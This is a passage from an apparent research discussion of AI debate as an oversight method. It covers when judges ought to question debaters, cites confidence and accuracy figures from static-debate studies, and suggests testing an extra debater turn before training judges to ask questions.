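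A judge could also read a static debate first and question the debaters only if still unsure. In Khan and colleagues' static debates, judges were at least 75% confident on 65% of the questions, and 94% of those verdicts were right. Overall accuracy was 88%, so the other 35% of the questions must have accounted for about two-thirds of the mistakes. Limiting interaction to those less confident cases would avoid most of the waiting, and other judges could still reuse the original transcript. Nobody seems to have tried this, and it wouldn't catch a confident judge's mistakes.

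The potential benefit is larger in training, because a few wrong rulings can cause a much larger error in what the model learns. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* shows this effect. But the judge model's questions would first have to improve its rulings, and GPT-4-Turbo's questions didn't. A weak judge may have the most to gain. When Kenton and colleagues stopped their judge from reasoning before it ruled and limited it to very short responses, letting the solver reply to the critic made the judge more reliable. The reply didn't help their normal judge. A developer could therefore start by testing whether one more turn from the debaters helps, which takes less work than teaching a judge to ask questions.
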